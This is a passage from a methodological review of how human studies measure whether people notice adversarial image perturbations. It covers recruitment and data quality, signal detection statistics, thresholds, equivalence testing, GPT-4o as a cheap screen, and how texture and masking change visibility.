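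Experimenters have little control over viewing conditions online. In *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of how well people answer questions about pictures, the 100 online participants had 30 different monitor resolutions. The study fixed the physical size of the images with a credit-card test, in which participants typically adjust a shape on the screen until it matches a real card. The researchers could only ask online participants to keep a certain distance from the screen, whereas laboratory participants used a chin rest.

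Display times can be less consistent in a laboratory than online. *HumanVQA* also includes very brief displays, with a median of 84 milliseconds online and 87 in person. Only 0.2% of these displays lasted longer than 100 milliseconds online, compared with 16% in person, probably because eye-tracking software was running in the same browser. Experimenters who limit viewing time should record how long each image actually stayed on the screen.

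Having all participants use the same monitor removes differences between screens and makes attacks easier to compare, but the detection rate then applies only to that monitor. If the goal is to predict what people notice on their own phones and laptops, it is better to let participants use their own devices, as long as the experimenter records which ones they used.

### Who takes part

Liu and colleagues recruited senior undergraduates and graduate students in computer science at their own three institutions to resemble system administrators and users of machine learning. Some of the students already knew about adversarial attacks. Such participants may recognise artificial noise better than the general public, so the detection rates could be higher than ordinary users would achieve, even in the task meant to imitate those users.

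Liu and colleagues first planned to recruit participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In a pilot, they paid workers with approval rates above 95% to complete 200 side-by-side questionnaires, at $0.50 each. As checks, each questionnaire included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones. The workers said the images were different in about half of the pairs of each kind, which is close to random. Liu and colleagues stopped using the platform because of the cost and the poor data.

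Liu and colleagues point to reports of fraudulent workers and bots on Mechanical Turk. Low pay doesn't look like the explanation, because $0.50 works out at nearly $20 an hour at the students' median pace of 91 seconds. Papernot and colleagues apparently didn't have the same trouble with workers when they used Mechanical Turk in 2015 to study handwritten digits, since their participants identified nearly all of the unaltered digits correctly.

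The check pairs exposed the failure. Without them, a detection rate near 50% could have been mistaken for evidence that people notice about half of all perturbations. High approval rates didn't prevent the problem, and participants' self-reports aren't fully reliable either. Fazlija and colleagues recruited only people who said they weren't colour-blind and still recorded 104 failures on a colour-vision test, though many of these probably came from inattention. It is safer to test the ability a task requires than to ask participants whether they have it.

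Experts are the right participants when experts will be looking at the images, but long experience doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. Of the five radiologists, the one with 14 years' experience caught the fewest fakes before training, and the one with seven years caught the most. With differences this large, one or two experts can't represent the profession, and an average over all five hides variation that a hospital would want to know about.

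### A checklist for matching the task to the question

- **Can anyone see the change at all?** Show the original beside the suspect image, at full size and without a time limit, and ask whether they are the same. Make a third to a half of the pairs identical.
- **Would an auditor who knows the data pick it out?** Give participants clean reference images from the same source, but never the original, and ask whether the suspect image has been altered.
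- **Would an operator notice it at work?** Show each image once and alone, on the operator's usual kind of screen and at the usual pace. Recruit people who do the job, and keep perturbed images in the minority.
- **Which of two attacks is easier to notice?** Use the same photographs, budget and display for both, and split the versions at random between participants. A rating scale will pick up smaller differences than a yes-or-no question.
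- **Does training help?** Test the same people before and after with new images each time, and compare false alarms as well as detections.
- **Are the answers usable?** Include a few images or pairs with an obvious answer, and decide before the study starts how many mistakes on them will exclude a participant.

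## Turning yes-or-no answers into a measure of sensitivity

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a person who calls an image perturbed may be suspicious of every image. Someone who flags 80% of perturbed images and 80% of clean ones can't tell them apart.

### Seeing and suspecting

Signal detection theory is a standard way to combine the two rates. It assumes that every image gives the observer some impression of having been tampered with, and that the strength of this impression varies. A clean photograph taken in poor light can look more suspicious than a perturbed one. A graph of how often each strength occurs would show two bell curves, one for clean images and one for perturbed images, with the second centered at a higher strength. As *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains, experimenters can use the observer's answers to estimate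 how much the curves overlap.

The observer says "perturbed" when the impression is stronger than a cut-off, the response criterion. The detection rate, H, is the share of the perturbed curve that lies above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the clean curve that lies above it. An observer who lowers the cut-off raises both rates without getting any better at telling perturbed images from clean ones.

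The calculation uses a function, z, that converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity and the criterion are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Perception researchers routinely use these formulas, for instance in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*. The value of d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the observer can't tell perturbed images from clean ones. The value of c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. The observer is reluctant to say "perturbed" when c is positive and says it readily when c is negative.

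The same detection rate of 80% can come from very different observers:

| False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 1.4 | −0.16 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.55 |
| 80% | 0 | −0.84 |

A low detection rate can mislead in the same way. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, participants flagged 27.4% of images perturbed at 8/255 and 6.9% of clean ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.9, which means they had some ability to tell the two apart, and a c of about 1.0, which means they were reluctant to flag an image. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion (c = 0), they would have flagged 67% of the perturbed images and 33% of the clean ones. At 16/255 they flagged 42% of the perturbed images, but they also flagged more of the clean ones. If their false-alarm rate had reached 15%, their sensitivity would have been no higher than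 at 8/255.

Both formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. If a perturbation is obvious in some photographs and hidden in others, the perturbed curve is wider, and d′ depends somewhat on the criterion. A rating scale helps experimenters check the assumption, because each point on the scale works as a separate criterion with its own detection and false-alarm rates.

### Worked example: taking away the reference images

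Liu and colleagues asked participants to judge suspect images, either after seeing three clean images from the same dataset or with no reference images. They published the rates in the table, and the other rows are our own calculations.

| | With reference images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (H) | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 12.46% | 23.70% |
| z(H) | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| z(F) | −1.15 | −0.72 |
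| d′ | 1.46 | 1.18 |
| c | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Participants without references detected more of the altered images, but their d′ was lower. Their detection rate was higher because they used a looser criterion for calling any image suspicious, which led them to flag some extra altered images and many extra clean ones.

WaNet, a backdoor attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture, shows this even more clearly. Participants could barely see the warping with or without references. Using the false-alarm rates in the table, d′ was about 0.2 with references and 0.3 without. Detection nearly doubled without references, from 17.8% to 32.6%, but false alarms also rose, so the detection rates alone don't show that references make people miss the attack.

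The conclusion that participants didn't see better without references also holds under a rival model, high-threshold theory. This model assumes that observers either detect a signal or guess, so experimenters can correct for guessing with 1 − (1 − H)/(1 − F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of vision in mice, compares this correction with signal detection theory. For Liu and colleagues' rates, the correction gives almost the same true detection rate with references (56.8%) as without (57.9%), whereas signal detection theory suggests that people saw worse without them.

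The side-by-side task doesn't belong in this comparison because participants judged whether two images were the same. That judgement depends on their impressions of both images, so calculating d′ from it requires a different formula.

### What pooled rates can hide

Liu and colleagues' rates are averages over 20 attacks and six datasets, so the values of d′ above don't describe any particular attack. Pooling can also make d′ too low. Suppose that people have a d′ of 1.9 for photographs and for digits, but are much more suspicious of the digits:

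| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 60.0% | 5.0% | 1.9 |
| Digits | 96.9% | 48.8% | 1.9 |
| Both pooled | 78.5% | 26.9% | 1.4 |

The pooled value is lower than either of the values that went into it. These numbers are invented except for the false-alarm rate for digits, which Liu and colleagues measured for MNIST-M without references. Their false-alarm rates differed more between datasets when participants had no references, which alone could explain some of the fall in d′ from 1.46 to 1.18. The shift towards judging more images to be perturbed is the more reliable finding.

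Experimenters can avoid the problem by calculating d′ separately for each dataset and each person, then averaging. But each person often gives too few answers for this. Each participant in the bird survey judged only ten clean photographs, and many probably called none of them perturbed. A false-alarm rate of zero makes z(F) minus infinity, so d′ becomes infinite.

*Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of how mental imagery affects detection, handles such cases by adding half an answer to the count that is zero. Another common fix, the log-linear correction, adds half an answer to the detections and half to the false alarms, and one to each total. With this correction, someone who flags eight of ten perturbed photographs and none of ten clean ones has rates of 8.5/11 and 0.5/11, and a d′ of 2.4. If they flag one clean photograph, d′ drops to about 1.8. When one answer changes d′ this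 much, it is better to fit a single statistical model to everyone's answers that allows people to differ in sensitivity and criterion.

### From detection rates to a threshold

A d′ describes one perturbation budget. To find the budget at which people start to notice, experimenters test several and fit a psychometric function, a curve that relates the size of the perturbation to the probability of a "perturbed" answer. A common form is:

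P(ε) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(ε)

Here F(ε) (not the false-alarm rate) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate, γ, is the value of P when there is no perturbation. The lapse rate, λ, is how far P stays below 100% even when the perturbation is obvious, because people sometimes look away or press the wrong key.

The guess rate, γ, depends on the task. If observers must pick the perturbed image from a pair, guessing is right half the time, so γ is 0.5. For yes-or-no tasks, *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* sets γ to 0. This is reasonable for a faint light in a dark room, where people seldom report a light that isn't there. Setting γ to 0 would be a mistake in most perturbation studies, where γ is the false-alarm rate and can easily be 10% or 20%. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using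 Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, which tests whether people see small spots of light, fits a false-positive rate of up to 5%.

The lapse rate is harder to estimate. In the bird survey, participants missed up to a fifth of the perturbations at 8/255, the highest budget. Some of those misses could be lapses, but some of the perturbations could have been too faint to see. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns against treating every error on the easiest stimuli as a lapse, since they can also come from low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli. A few images at 16/255 or 32/255 would help experimenters tell lapses apart from failures to see the perturbation.

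"Threshold" can refer to several points on the curve. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* uses the midpoint between the lower and upper bounds. Other papers use the point where observers answer "yes" 50% of the time, or some other fixed percentage. The table applies three definitions to an invented curve with false-alarm rates of 5% and 30%. The lapse rate is 10% and F(ε) is the same in both columns.

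| Definition of the threshold | 5% false alarms | 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| "Perturbed" half the time | 3.5/255 | 2.5/255 |
| "Perturbed" three-quarters of the time | 5.3/255 | 4.7/255 |
| Midpoint between the bounds | 3.3/255 | 3.3/255 |

The more suspicious group appears to notice smaller perturbations under the first definition, although only its guessing has changed. The midpoint does not change, but only because this curve treats false alarms as pure guesses. If people instead lower their criterion for answering yes, as signal detection theory assumes, the S-shaped part of the curve also moves.

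Experimenters can avoid this by defining the threshold as the budget at which d′ reaches a set value, such as 1. At a d′ of 1, observers with a 5% false alarm rate detect 26% of the perturbed images, and those with a 30% rate detect 68%. In a forced choice between two images, observers with the same d′ choose correctly 76% of the time. This is close to the 75% that researchers often use to define a just noticeable difference, so thresholds from the two tasks become roughly comparable.

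### A threshold from one doctor and three images

Some published thresholds come from very few answers. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to one doctor's judgements of three tissue images. This gave a threshold of ε = 0.19 for perturbations computed against a ResNet and 0.13 for those computed against a vision transformer. If the doctor saw each image once at each of the 50 strengths, each threshold comes from 150 answers.

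No statistical method can estimate how much doctors differ using answers from only one, even if a curve fitted to 150 answers looks precise. A figure caption in the paper nevertheless labels 0.19 the "average threshold for human perception". The difference between 0.19 and 0.13 is also weak evidence that perturbations made against the transformer are easier to see.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also don't state the scale on which they measure ε. Converting the thresholds to about 48/255 and 33/255 assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1, but many classifiers first standardise the colours, dividing them by their typical spread in ImageNet. If the attack was applied to standardised values, the thresholds would be only about 11/255 and 7/255, much closer to the budgets at which people noticed perturbations in other studies.

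Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues use the thresholds to decide which attacks matter. They consider attacks at ε = 0.1 of little practical relevance because people might see them, and concentrate on strengths up to 0.0015, which they call sub-visual. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.0015 is about 0.4 of a brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit file. Saving the image in that format would round the change away, so no human study is needed to show that it is invisible. Visibility is uncertain from about 1/255 to 16/255, a range almost entirely between the strengths they call sub-visual and the one they dismiss.

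### How precise is a detection rate?

The bird survey is at the other extreme in size, with ten answers per budget from each of Redgrave and Czajka's 330 participants. If all 3,300 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval around a detection rate of 80% would be:

±1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 3,300) = ±1.4 percentage points

Answers from the same person aren't independent. Some people have sharper eyes, better screens or a lower criterion than others, which affects all of their answers. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if answers from the same person are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person gives the same answer every time. With m answers per person, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the answers were independent.

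Redgrave and Czajka do not report this correlation, so ρ = 0.2 is an assumption. With ten answers each, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 3,300 answers carry as much information as about 1,180 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±2.3 points.

| Participants and answers at one budget | Assumed correlation | 95% interval around 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 330 people, 10 answers each | 0 | ±1.4 points |
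| 330 people, 10 answers each | 0.2 | ±2.3 points |
| 66 people, 50 answers each | 0.2 | ±4.5 points |

An interval of ±2.3 points is still narrow, and correlated answers don't change the survey's main result. Correlation matters much more in small studies. As the last row shows, collecting the same number of answers from fewer people gives a much less precise result.

Photographs create the same problem, because a perturbation that is easy to see in one photograph will be easy for everyone who sees it. The effect was probably small in the bird survey, since each photograph received only about three answers per budget. A study that shows 20 photographs to hundreds of people gives very precise results for those 20, but the results may be a poor guide to other photographs.

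Comparisons between budgets are often more precise than the rates themselves. When the same people judge the same photographs at 4/255 and 8/255, a suspicious participant raises both rates, and much of that increase cancels out in the comparison. A mixed-effects model can account for differences among people and photographs by estimating them together with the effect of the budget. A simpler method is to recalculate the result thousands of times, each time drawing participants at random from the sample with all their answers, and see how much the result varies.

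### Showing that people do not notice

Attackers and researchers often want to show that a perturbation is invisible, which is harder than showing that people can see it. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) is one of the better attempts. It tested whether people could see perturbations designed to change the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the primate brain involved in recognising objects. Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk completed about 138,000 trials. In each trial, they saw two images for a tenth of a second apiece, separated by a brief grey screen, and said whether the images were completely identical.

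Each perturbed image and its clean version were paired in four ways: clean then perturbed, perturbed then clean, perturbed twice, and clean twice. Half of the pairs were therefore identical, so anyone who guessed or always gave the same answer would have been right 50% of the time. Participants were right 51% of the time for perturbations of size 1. On trials with two entirely different pictures they were right 97.4% of the time, so they were paying attention.

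This size is an L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, not a budget in levels. Changing every colour value in one of these images by 1/255 would give an L2 norm of about 1.5, so the perturbations were smaller overall than that. This fits the bird survey, in which people almost always missed perturbations at 1/255. The result doesn't show that people would miss the perturbations with unlimited time, since a tenth of a second is too short to search an image for faint noise.

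An accuracy of 51% is close to chance, but many results are harder to interpret. A p-value above 0.05 for the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate doesn't show that people can't see the perturbation, though researchers often conclude that it does. Suppose participants flag 15 of 50 perturbed images and 10 of 50 clean ones. The difference isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.25), but its 95% interval runs from −7 to +27 percentage points, so people might see nothing or might catch a quarter of the attacks. Treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of invisibility also makes researchers more likely to call an attack invisible when their study is small.

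Equivalence testing assumes that two rates differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise, which reverses the assumption of an ordinary significance test. The researcher first decides how large a difference would be too small to matter, for example 5 percentage points. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, then checks whether the data rule out both a difference above +5 points and one below −5. The researcher can call the two rates equivalent only if both tests succeed, which means that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie between −5 and +5 points.

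The study with 50 images of each kind fails this test. A larger study that collected 3,000 independent answers for each kind of image and found rates of 21% and 20% would pass, because its 90% interval would run from −0.7 to +2.7 points. An even larger study could find a statistically significant difference of one point and still show equivalence, since a real difference can be too small to matter.

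### SCOOTER: screening, ratings and a margin

Fazlija and colleagues built their SCOOTER framework around equivalence testing. They first published it in 2025 and have since revised it. Their main experiments tested six attacks with 346 participants, using a separate group for each attack.

Participants who passed the colour-vision test and the comprehension check rated 106 images in random order: 50 unmodified photographs, 50 modified ones and six attention checks. All the checks came in the first three-quarters of the task, so tiredness near the end wouldn't disqualify anyone. The median participant took about six seconds per image.

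Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether the exact screening rules mattered. For one attack, they admitted seven people who had got only four of the six pairs in the comprehension check right, one fewer than required, and the average rating of modified images moved from −1.67 to −1.65. Extra filters for fast or repetitive answers had similarly small effects. People who finished quickly tended to perform better, so a strict minimum time could remove good participants. Screening probably matters most for keeping out people who haven't understood the task at all.

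Fazlija and colleagues had participants rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They counted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and modified images differed by no more than 0.2. To choose this margin, they drew 50 million random samples of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and recorded each sample's average rating of the unmodified photographs. The widest range in any experiment was 0.75 to 1.11, or roughly 0.2 either side of the overall average.

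The margin therefore reflects how much ratings of real photographs vary by chance, not how much visibility an attacker can tolerate. It is still fairly strict. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 or 1.3, so a difference of 0.2 is roughly comparable to a d′ of 0.16. At that d′, someone with a false-alarm rate of 20% would detect about 25% of modified images.

All six attacks missed the margin by a wide distance:

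| Attack | How it changes the image | Real images | Modified images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions with a colourisation model | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours objects from a library of realistic colours | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Alters the image inside an image generator | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
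| AdvPP | Samples a similar image from an image generator | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Searches an image generator for a related picture | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

These results show that people can see the attacks. Failing an equivalence test doesn't show this by itself, since a study may be too small. But even AdvPP, the least conspicuous attack, had a difference more than five times the margin, and the p-values near 1 mean that a test in the opposite direction would have given strong evidence of a difference above 0.2. In a seventh study, 50 people rated images from an attack designed to work on models it hadn't been tuned against. The difference was 1.01, so this attack also failed the equivalence test.

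None of the six attacks has a pixel budget. They can change a colour value by any amount, so the results don't show whether people notice a perturbation of 4/255 or 8/255. Fazlija and colleagues also attacked a model with adversarial training at 4/255 to force the attacks beyond small pixel changes, which may have made the changes more visible. Researchers who study pixel budgets can still use the screening, the ratings and the equivalence test, but should choose a margin that suits their own question.

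### GPT-4o as a first screen

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tried a cheaper first step. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, much the same instructions as the participants received and had it rate each image separately. Rating 2,966 images this way would cost about $5.

GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs. It gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the images from four of the attacks, 61% of those from ACA and only 29% of those from AdvPP. Its average rating for AdvPP was +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, whereas people's was −0.52. GPT-4o still had some ability to tell AdvPP images from real photographs. It called at most 4.2% of the real photographs modified, compared with 29% of the AdvPP images, so its d′ for AdvPP was at least 1.2.

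Automatic measures of image quality did worse. A combined score from eight measures ranked the Natural Color Fool attack best, although participants found it the most conspicuous. TOPIQ, the measure that agreed best with people on individual images, had a rank correlation of 0.46 for one attack and below 0.3 for the other five.

A model like GPT-4o can screen out noticeable attacks before a human study. If it flags most of the modified images and few of the real ones, people will probably notice the attack too. If it flags few of the modified images, as with AdvPP, researchers still need to test the attack on people. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and may miss fewer modified images, but researchers would need to measure how well each one agrees with human observers. They would also need to measure this separately for small pixel perturbations, which these six attacks don't represent.

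## Why the same budget is visible in one image and hidden in another

Two pixel perturbations with the same budget can differ greatly in how easy they are to see. Sen and colleagues measured this difference by having participants start with an unaltered photograph and strengthen a perturbation one step at a time until the picture just looked different to them.

### Thresholds for three photographs

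Each participant completed 34 trials. They pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the perturbation and the left one to weaken it, and could return to the original image. Thirty of the trials combined three photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels) with ten kinds of change. Two were adversarial perturbations against the Inception V3 classifier, one from the single-step attack and one from PGD. Sen and colleagues designed the other eight by hand. These ranged from changing one red value in one pixel to changing all 268,203 values in the picture, always by raising dark values and lowering bright ones by the same number of levels.

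The remaining four trials were attention checks. The picture stayed the same for 19 steps and turned very noisy at the 20th. Sen and colleagues kept only the participants who stopped between steps 18 and 22 all four times, which left 42 of the 68 recruits. This rule also removed anyone who reported a change long before it happened, so it partly served as a check on false alarms.

The table gives median thresholds for some of the changes. Most of these thresholds come from an earlier version of the study, in which Sen and colleagues report more of them.

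| Photograph | What changed | Values changed | Threshold in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Adversarial noise from the single-step attack | Nearly all | 4 |
| Panda | A central square of 101 × 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | The whole picture, dark values up and bright ones down | 268,203 | 9.5 |
| Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all three colours | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 |
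| Cat | A central square of 101 × 101 pixels | 30,603 | 12 |
| Cat | A central box of 8 × 12 pixels | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | 288 pixels around the eyes, red only | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 62 |

A budget of 8/255 is twice the threshold for adversarial noise on the panda, but less than a quarter of the threshold for the small box on the cat.

The last two rows show that no pixel norm matches perception. Both changes affect 288 values, so when they have the same size in levels, they also have the same L∞ norm, L2 norm and every other Lp norm. If one of these norms matched perception, people would have noticed both changes at the same level. But they noticed the change around the eyes at 37 levels and the scattered one at 62, probably because people look at an animal's eyes.

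In the panda image, people noticed a change to the central square at 6 levels but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5, even though that includes the square. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

### A ratio that should be 1

If a metric matched perception perfectly, every picture at its threshold would be the same distance from the original, regardless of what had changed. Sen and colleagues test this by dividing the largest threshold distance for a photograph by the smallest:

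κ = max d(x₀ + aᵥv, x₀) / min d(x₀ + aᵥv, x₀)

Here x₀ is the photograph, v is one of the ten kinds of change, aᵥ is the strength at which people just notice it, and d is the metric. The ratio is 1 for a perfect metric and grows as the metric gets worse. Using the ratio doesn't require choosing a budget first.

| Metric | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| L3 norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
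| L2 norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 1 − SSIM, a measure of lost structural similarity | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |

For L∞, the least visible kind of change had to be about 14 times as large as the most visible one before people noticed it. The true ratio could be higher, since ten kinds of change are unlikely to include the extremes. These figures also leave out trials in which participants gave up because they saw no difference even at 128 levels, the most the software allowed for the hand-made changes. When Sen and colleagues counted the thresholds in those trials as infinite and compared first quartiles instead of medians, the L∞ ratios rose to between 17 and 24.

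The much larger ratios for other metrics don't show that L∞ is the best metric for real attacks. For the panda, the L2 ratio of 142.6 compares a change to the whole picture with a change to a single red value. Participants gave up on about half of the single-value trials, so the smallest distance comes from the people who reported seeing something. Few attackers would change only a single value or change the whole picture evenly. Among changes that cover the whole panda, the L∞ thresholds differ by a factor of only about 2.4 (4 levels for adversarial noise and 9.5 for the even change), which is still more than the factor of 2 between the usual budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

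Observers noticed the adversarial noise in the panda image at 4/255. A defender who trains a model to resist perturbations of up to 8/255 therefore puts part of that effort into changes that an attentive inspector would have caught.

The cat shows the other error, ignoring a change that people miss. Inception V3 labelled it a lynx once the small box had changed by 20 levels, but the typical observer didn't notice the box until 35. A defence designed for 8/255 wouldn't count the changes between those values as attacks. The defender can't fix this by choosing a different budget, because raising it to 35/255 would cover the box but also allow noise at almost nine times the panda's threshold.

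The exact thresholds depend on the procedure. The picture changed in place each time a participant pressed a key, and people are good at spotting a flicker, so someone who sees only the finished picture would probably need a larger change to notice it. Participants also decided for themselves what counted as "just noticeable". But both problems apply to every kind of change, so they can't easily explain why one threshold is 14 times another. Using only three photographs is a greater limitation, because we can learn little from them about how thresholds vary across ordinary pictures.

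### Texture, brightness and the size of the grain

A change of 4 levels is small compared with the differences between neighbouring pixels in fur or gravel. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels are almost identical, so the same change may be the only visible detail. Existing texture makes added texture harder to see, an effect vision researchers call masking.

Engineers who design image compression and watermarks use masking to estimate how far each pixel can change before people notice. Fernandez, Douze and colleagues (2022), in *Active Image Indexing*, used such an estimate to hide small changes that make a picture easier to find in a database. They calculated the changes in much the same way as an adversarial attack. Their model starts from the average brightness B around a pixel. For backgrounds at or above mid-grey, the noticeable change is:

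L = 3 + 3(B − 127)/128

Texture raises the threshold. If C is the local gradient, a measure of how sharply brightness changes around the pixel, the texture term is:

M = 0.115 × 16 × C^2.4 / (C² + 26²)

The model then adds the two terms and subtracts 30% of the smaller one, because the effects overlap. For a fairly bright background (B = 180), this gives:

| Surroundings | Gradient C | Texture term M | Estimated threshold |
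|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly smooth | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Faint texture | 20 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| Strong texture | 100 | 10.9 | 13.8 |
| Very strong texture | 200 | 15.1 | 18.0 |

The threshold for brightness changes is more than three times as high in strong texture as on a smooth surface. The model then divides the allowed change between the colours, with a limit about five times as high for blue as for green, because green contributes far more to how bright a pixel looks.

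The threshold also rises in very dark areas, where people are less sensitive to small differences. The printed formula for dark backgrounds is probably missing a constant, because it falls to zero just below mid-grey and then jumps to 3, so it should be checked before the model is reused. The model is an engineering approximation, and its numbers shouldn't replace measured thresholds.

Fernandez and colleagues compare two altered versions of one seaside photograph. In the first, no pixel value changes by more than 4 levels, yet the perturbation is visible in the sea and sky. In the second, they use the model to place the changes, and the perturbation is much harder to see even though some values change by as much as 23 levels. This is the researchers' own judgement of a single picture, but it shows that a perturbation with nearly six times the L∞ norm can be better hidden.

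Göpfert and colleagues tested the same idea on 35 people. Their attack measures the entropy of the grey values around each pixel, which is zero when the values are identical and rises as they vary more. It then perturbs only the areas of high entropy. They compared this with an ordinary iterative attack that treats the whole picture alike. Both attacks ran until the classifier was 99% confident in a chosen wrong label, so they had the same effect on the model but could differ in the size of the perturbation.

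Participants called the evenly perturbed pictures identical to the originals less than half of the time, and the ones with hidden perturbations more than half of the time. The difference was very large compared with the variation between people (Cohen's d of about 2.3). The drawback of hiding the perturbation is that an attack confined to part of a picture usually has to change that part more. In one demonstration with random patches, an attack at 43% of full strength overall took 14 steps and one at 4% took 86. The hidden attack also left faint traces around sharp edges, which may be how participants told some of its pictures from the originals.

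The size of the grain also affects how visible the noise is. People see a striped pattern best when a few stripes fit into each degree of the visual field, and they become much less sensitive as the stripes get finer. Suppose the noise has a budget of 4/255 and the screen has 42 pixels per degree. If the noise alternates from one pixel to the next, it has 21 cycles per degree, which is fine enough to be hard to see at low contrast. If it comes in blocks four pixels wide, with the same budget, it has about 5 cycles per degree and is much easier to see.

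Very coarse changes are also hard to see, which may be why people tolerated an even change of 9.5 levels on the panda but only 4 levels of noise. For the macaw, the median threshold for PGD noise corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels, compared with 8.5 for the even change.

In Liu and colleagues' study, participants who saw reference images found noise harder to detect in ImageNet photographs, which have complex content, than in simpler pictures. Synthetic digits on clean backgrounds looked suspicious under most attacks. Small patches were also harder to notice in the larger photographs. The study can't fully separate the effects of content and size, because the photographs were both busier and larger than the other pictures.

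### Photographs, people and faces

A study by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, allows a comparison of several types of attack on ordinary photographs. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw an original and its perturbed version for one second each, in random order, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. They then said whether the two were the same or different. The blank hides the flicker that may have helped Sen and colleagues' participants. Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs, with three sizes of each attack:

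| Attack | What it changes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Each colour value, by up to 2, 4 or 8 levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | Any values, with a limit on the total | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | The numbers that encode a compressed picture | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | The positions of pixels, by small local shifts | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | Colours, with the same shift wherever a colour occurs | 14% | 42% | 75% |

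The percentages are the share of pairs that participants called different. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the L∞ attack at 4/255 raised the rate by only about 7 points. In the bird survey, most people noticed perturbations of 4/255, and over 80% noticed them at 8/255, compared with 39% here.

The two studies differ in many ways. Laidlaw and colleagues showed each picture for only a second, and they attacked adversarially trained models, which can change how the perturbations look. Bird photographs also often have a plain sky or blurred background, where noise is easy to see. Neither study reports results separately for smooth and textured pictures, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the gap comes from the photographs.

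A smaller average change can be more visible. Participants noticed the largest L2 attack more often than an L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 (8 levels), even though the L2 attack's size corresponds to an average change of about 6 levels in a 224 × 224 pixel image. An L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few places, where it may be easier to spot.

Photographs of people gave somewhat higher rates. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) attacked models that locate a person's joints. An extended version of the paper added a study with 36 participants. Each participant saw 31 pairs of images, with the original on the left, and rated the difference 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (perceptible and annoying).

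Shah and colleagues didn't publish how often people gave each rating. They estimated the probability that a person would notice the perturbation by fitting a normal curve to the ratings. This works poorly for a three-point scale, and their own averages show that the estimates are too low at small budgets. For example, an average of 1.14 means that between 7% and 14% of the ratings were above 1, with 7% if those were all 3s and 14% if they were all 2s.

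| Budget | Average rating | Published estimate of noticing | Range the average allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.14 | 1.03% | 7% to 14% |
| 2/255 | 1.15 | 1.12% | 8% to 15% |
| 4/255 | 1.44 | 17.34% | 22% to 44% |
| 8/255 | 1.96 | 47.93% | 48% to 96% |

The corrected ranges are wide, but the noticing rate at 4/255 is still clearly above the 11% that Laidlaw and colleagues found. Participants could compare the pictures side by side, which probably helped. Shah and colleagues don't mention including identical pairs, so some of the ratings above 1 could be false alarms. This matters most at 1/255 and 2/255, where the ranges are almost the same. The 31 pairs were also spread over six budgets, leaving only about five pairs for each.

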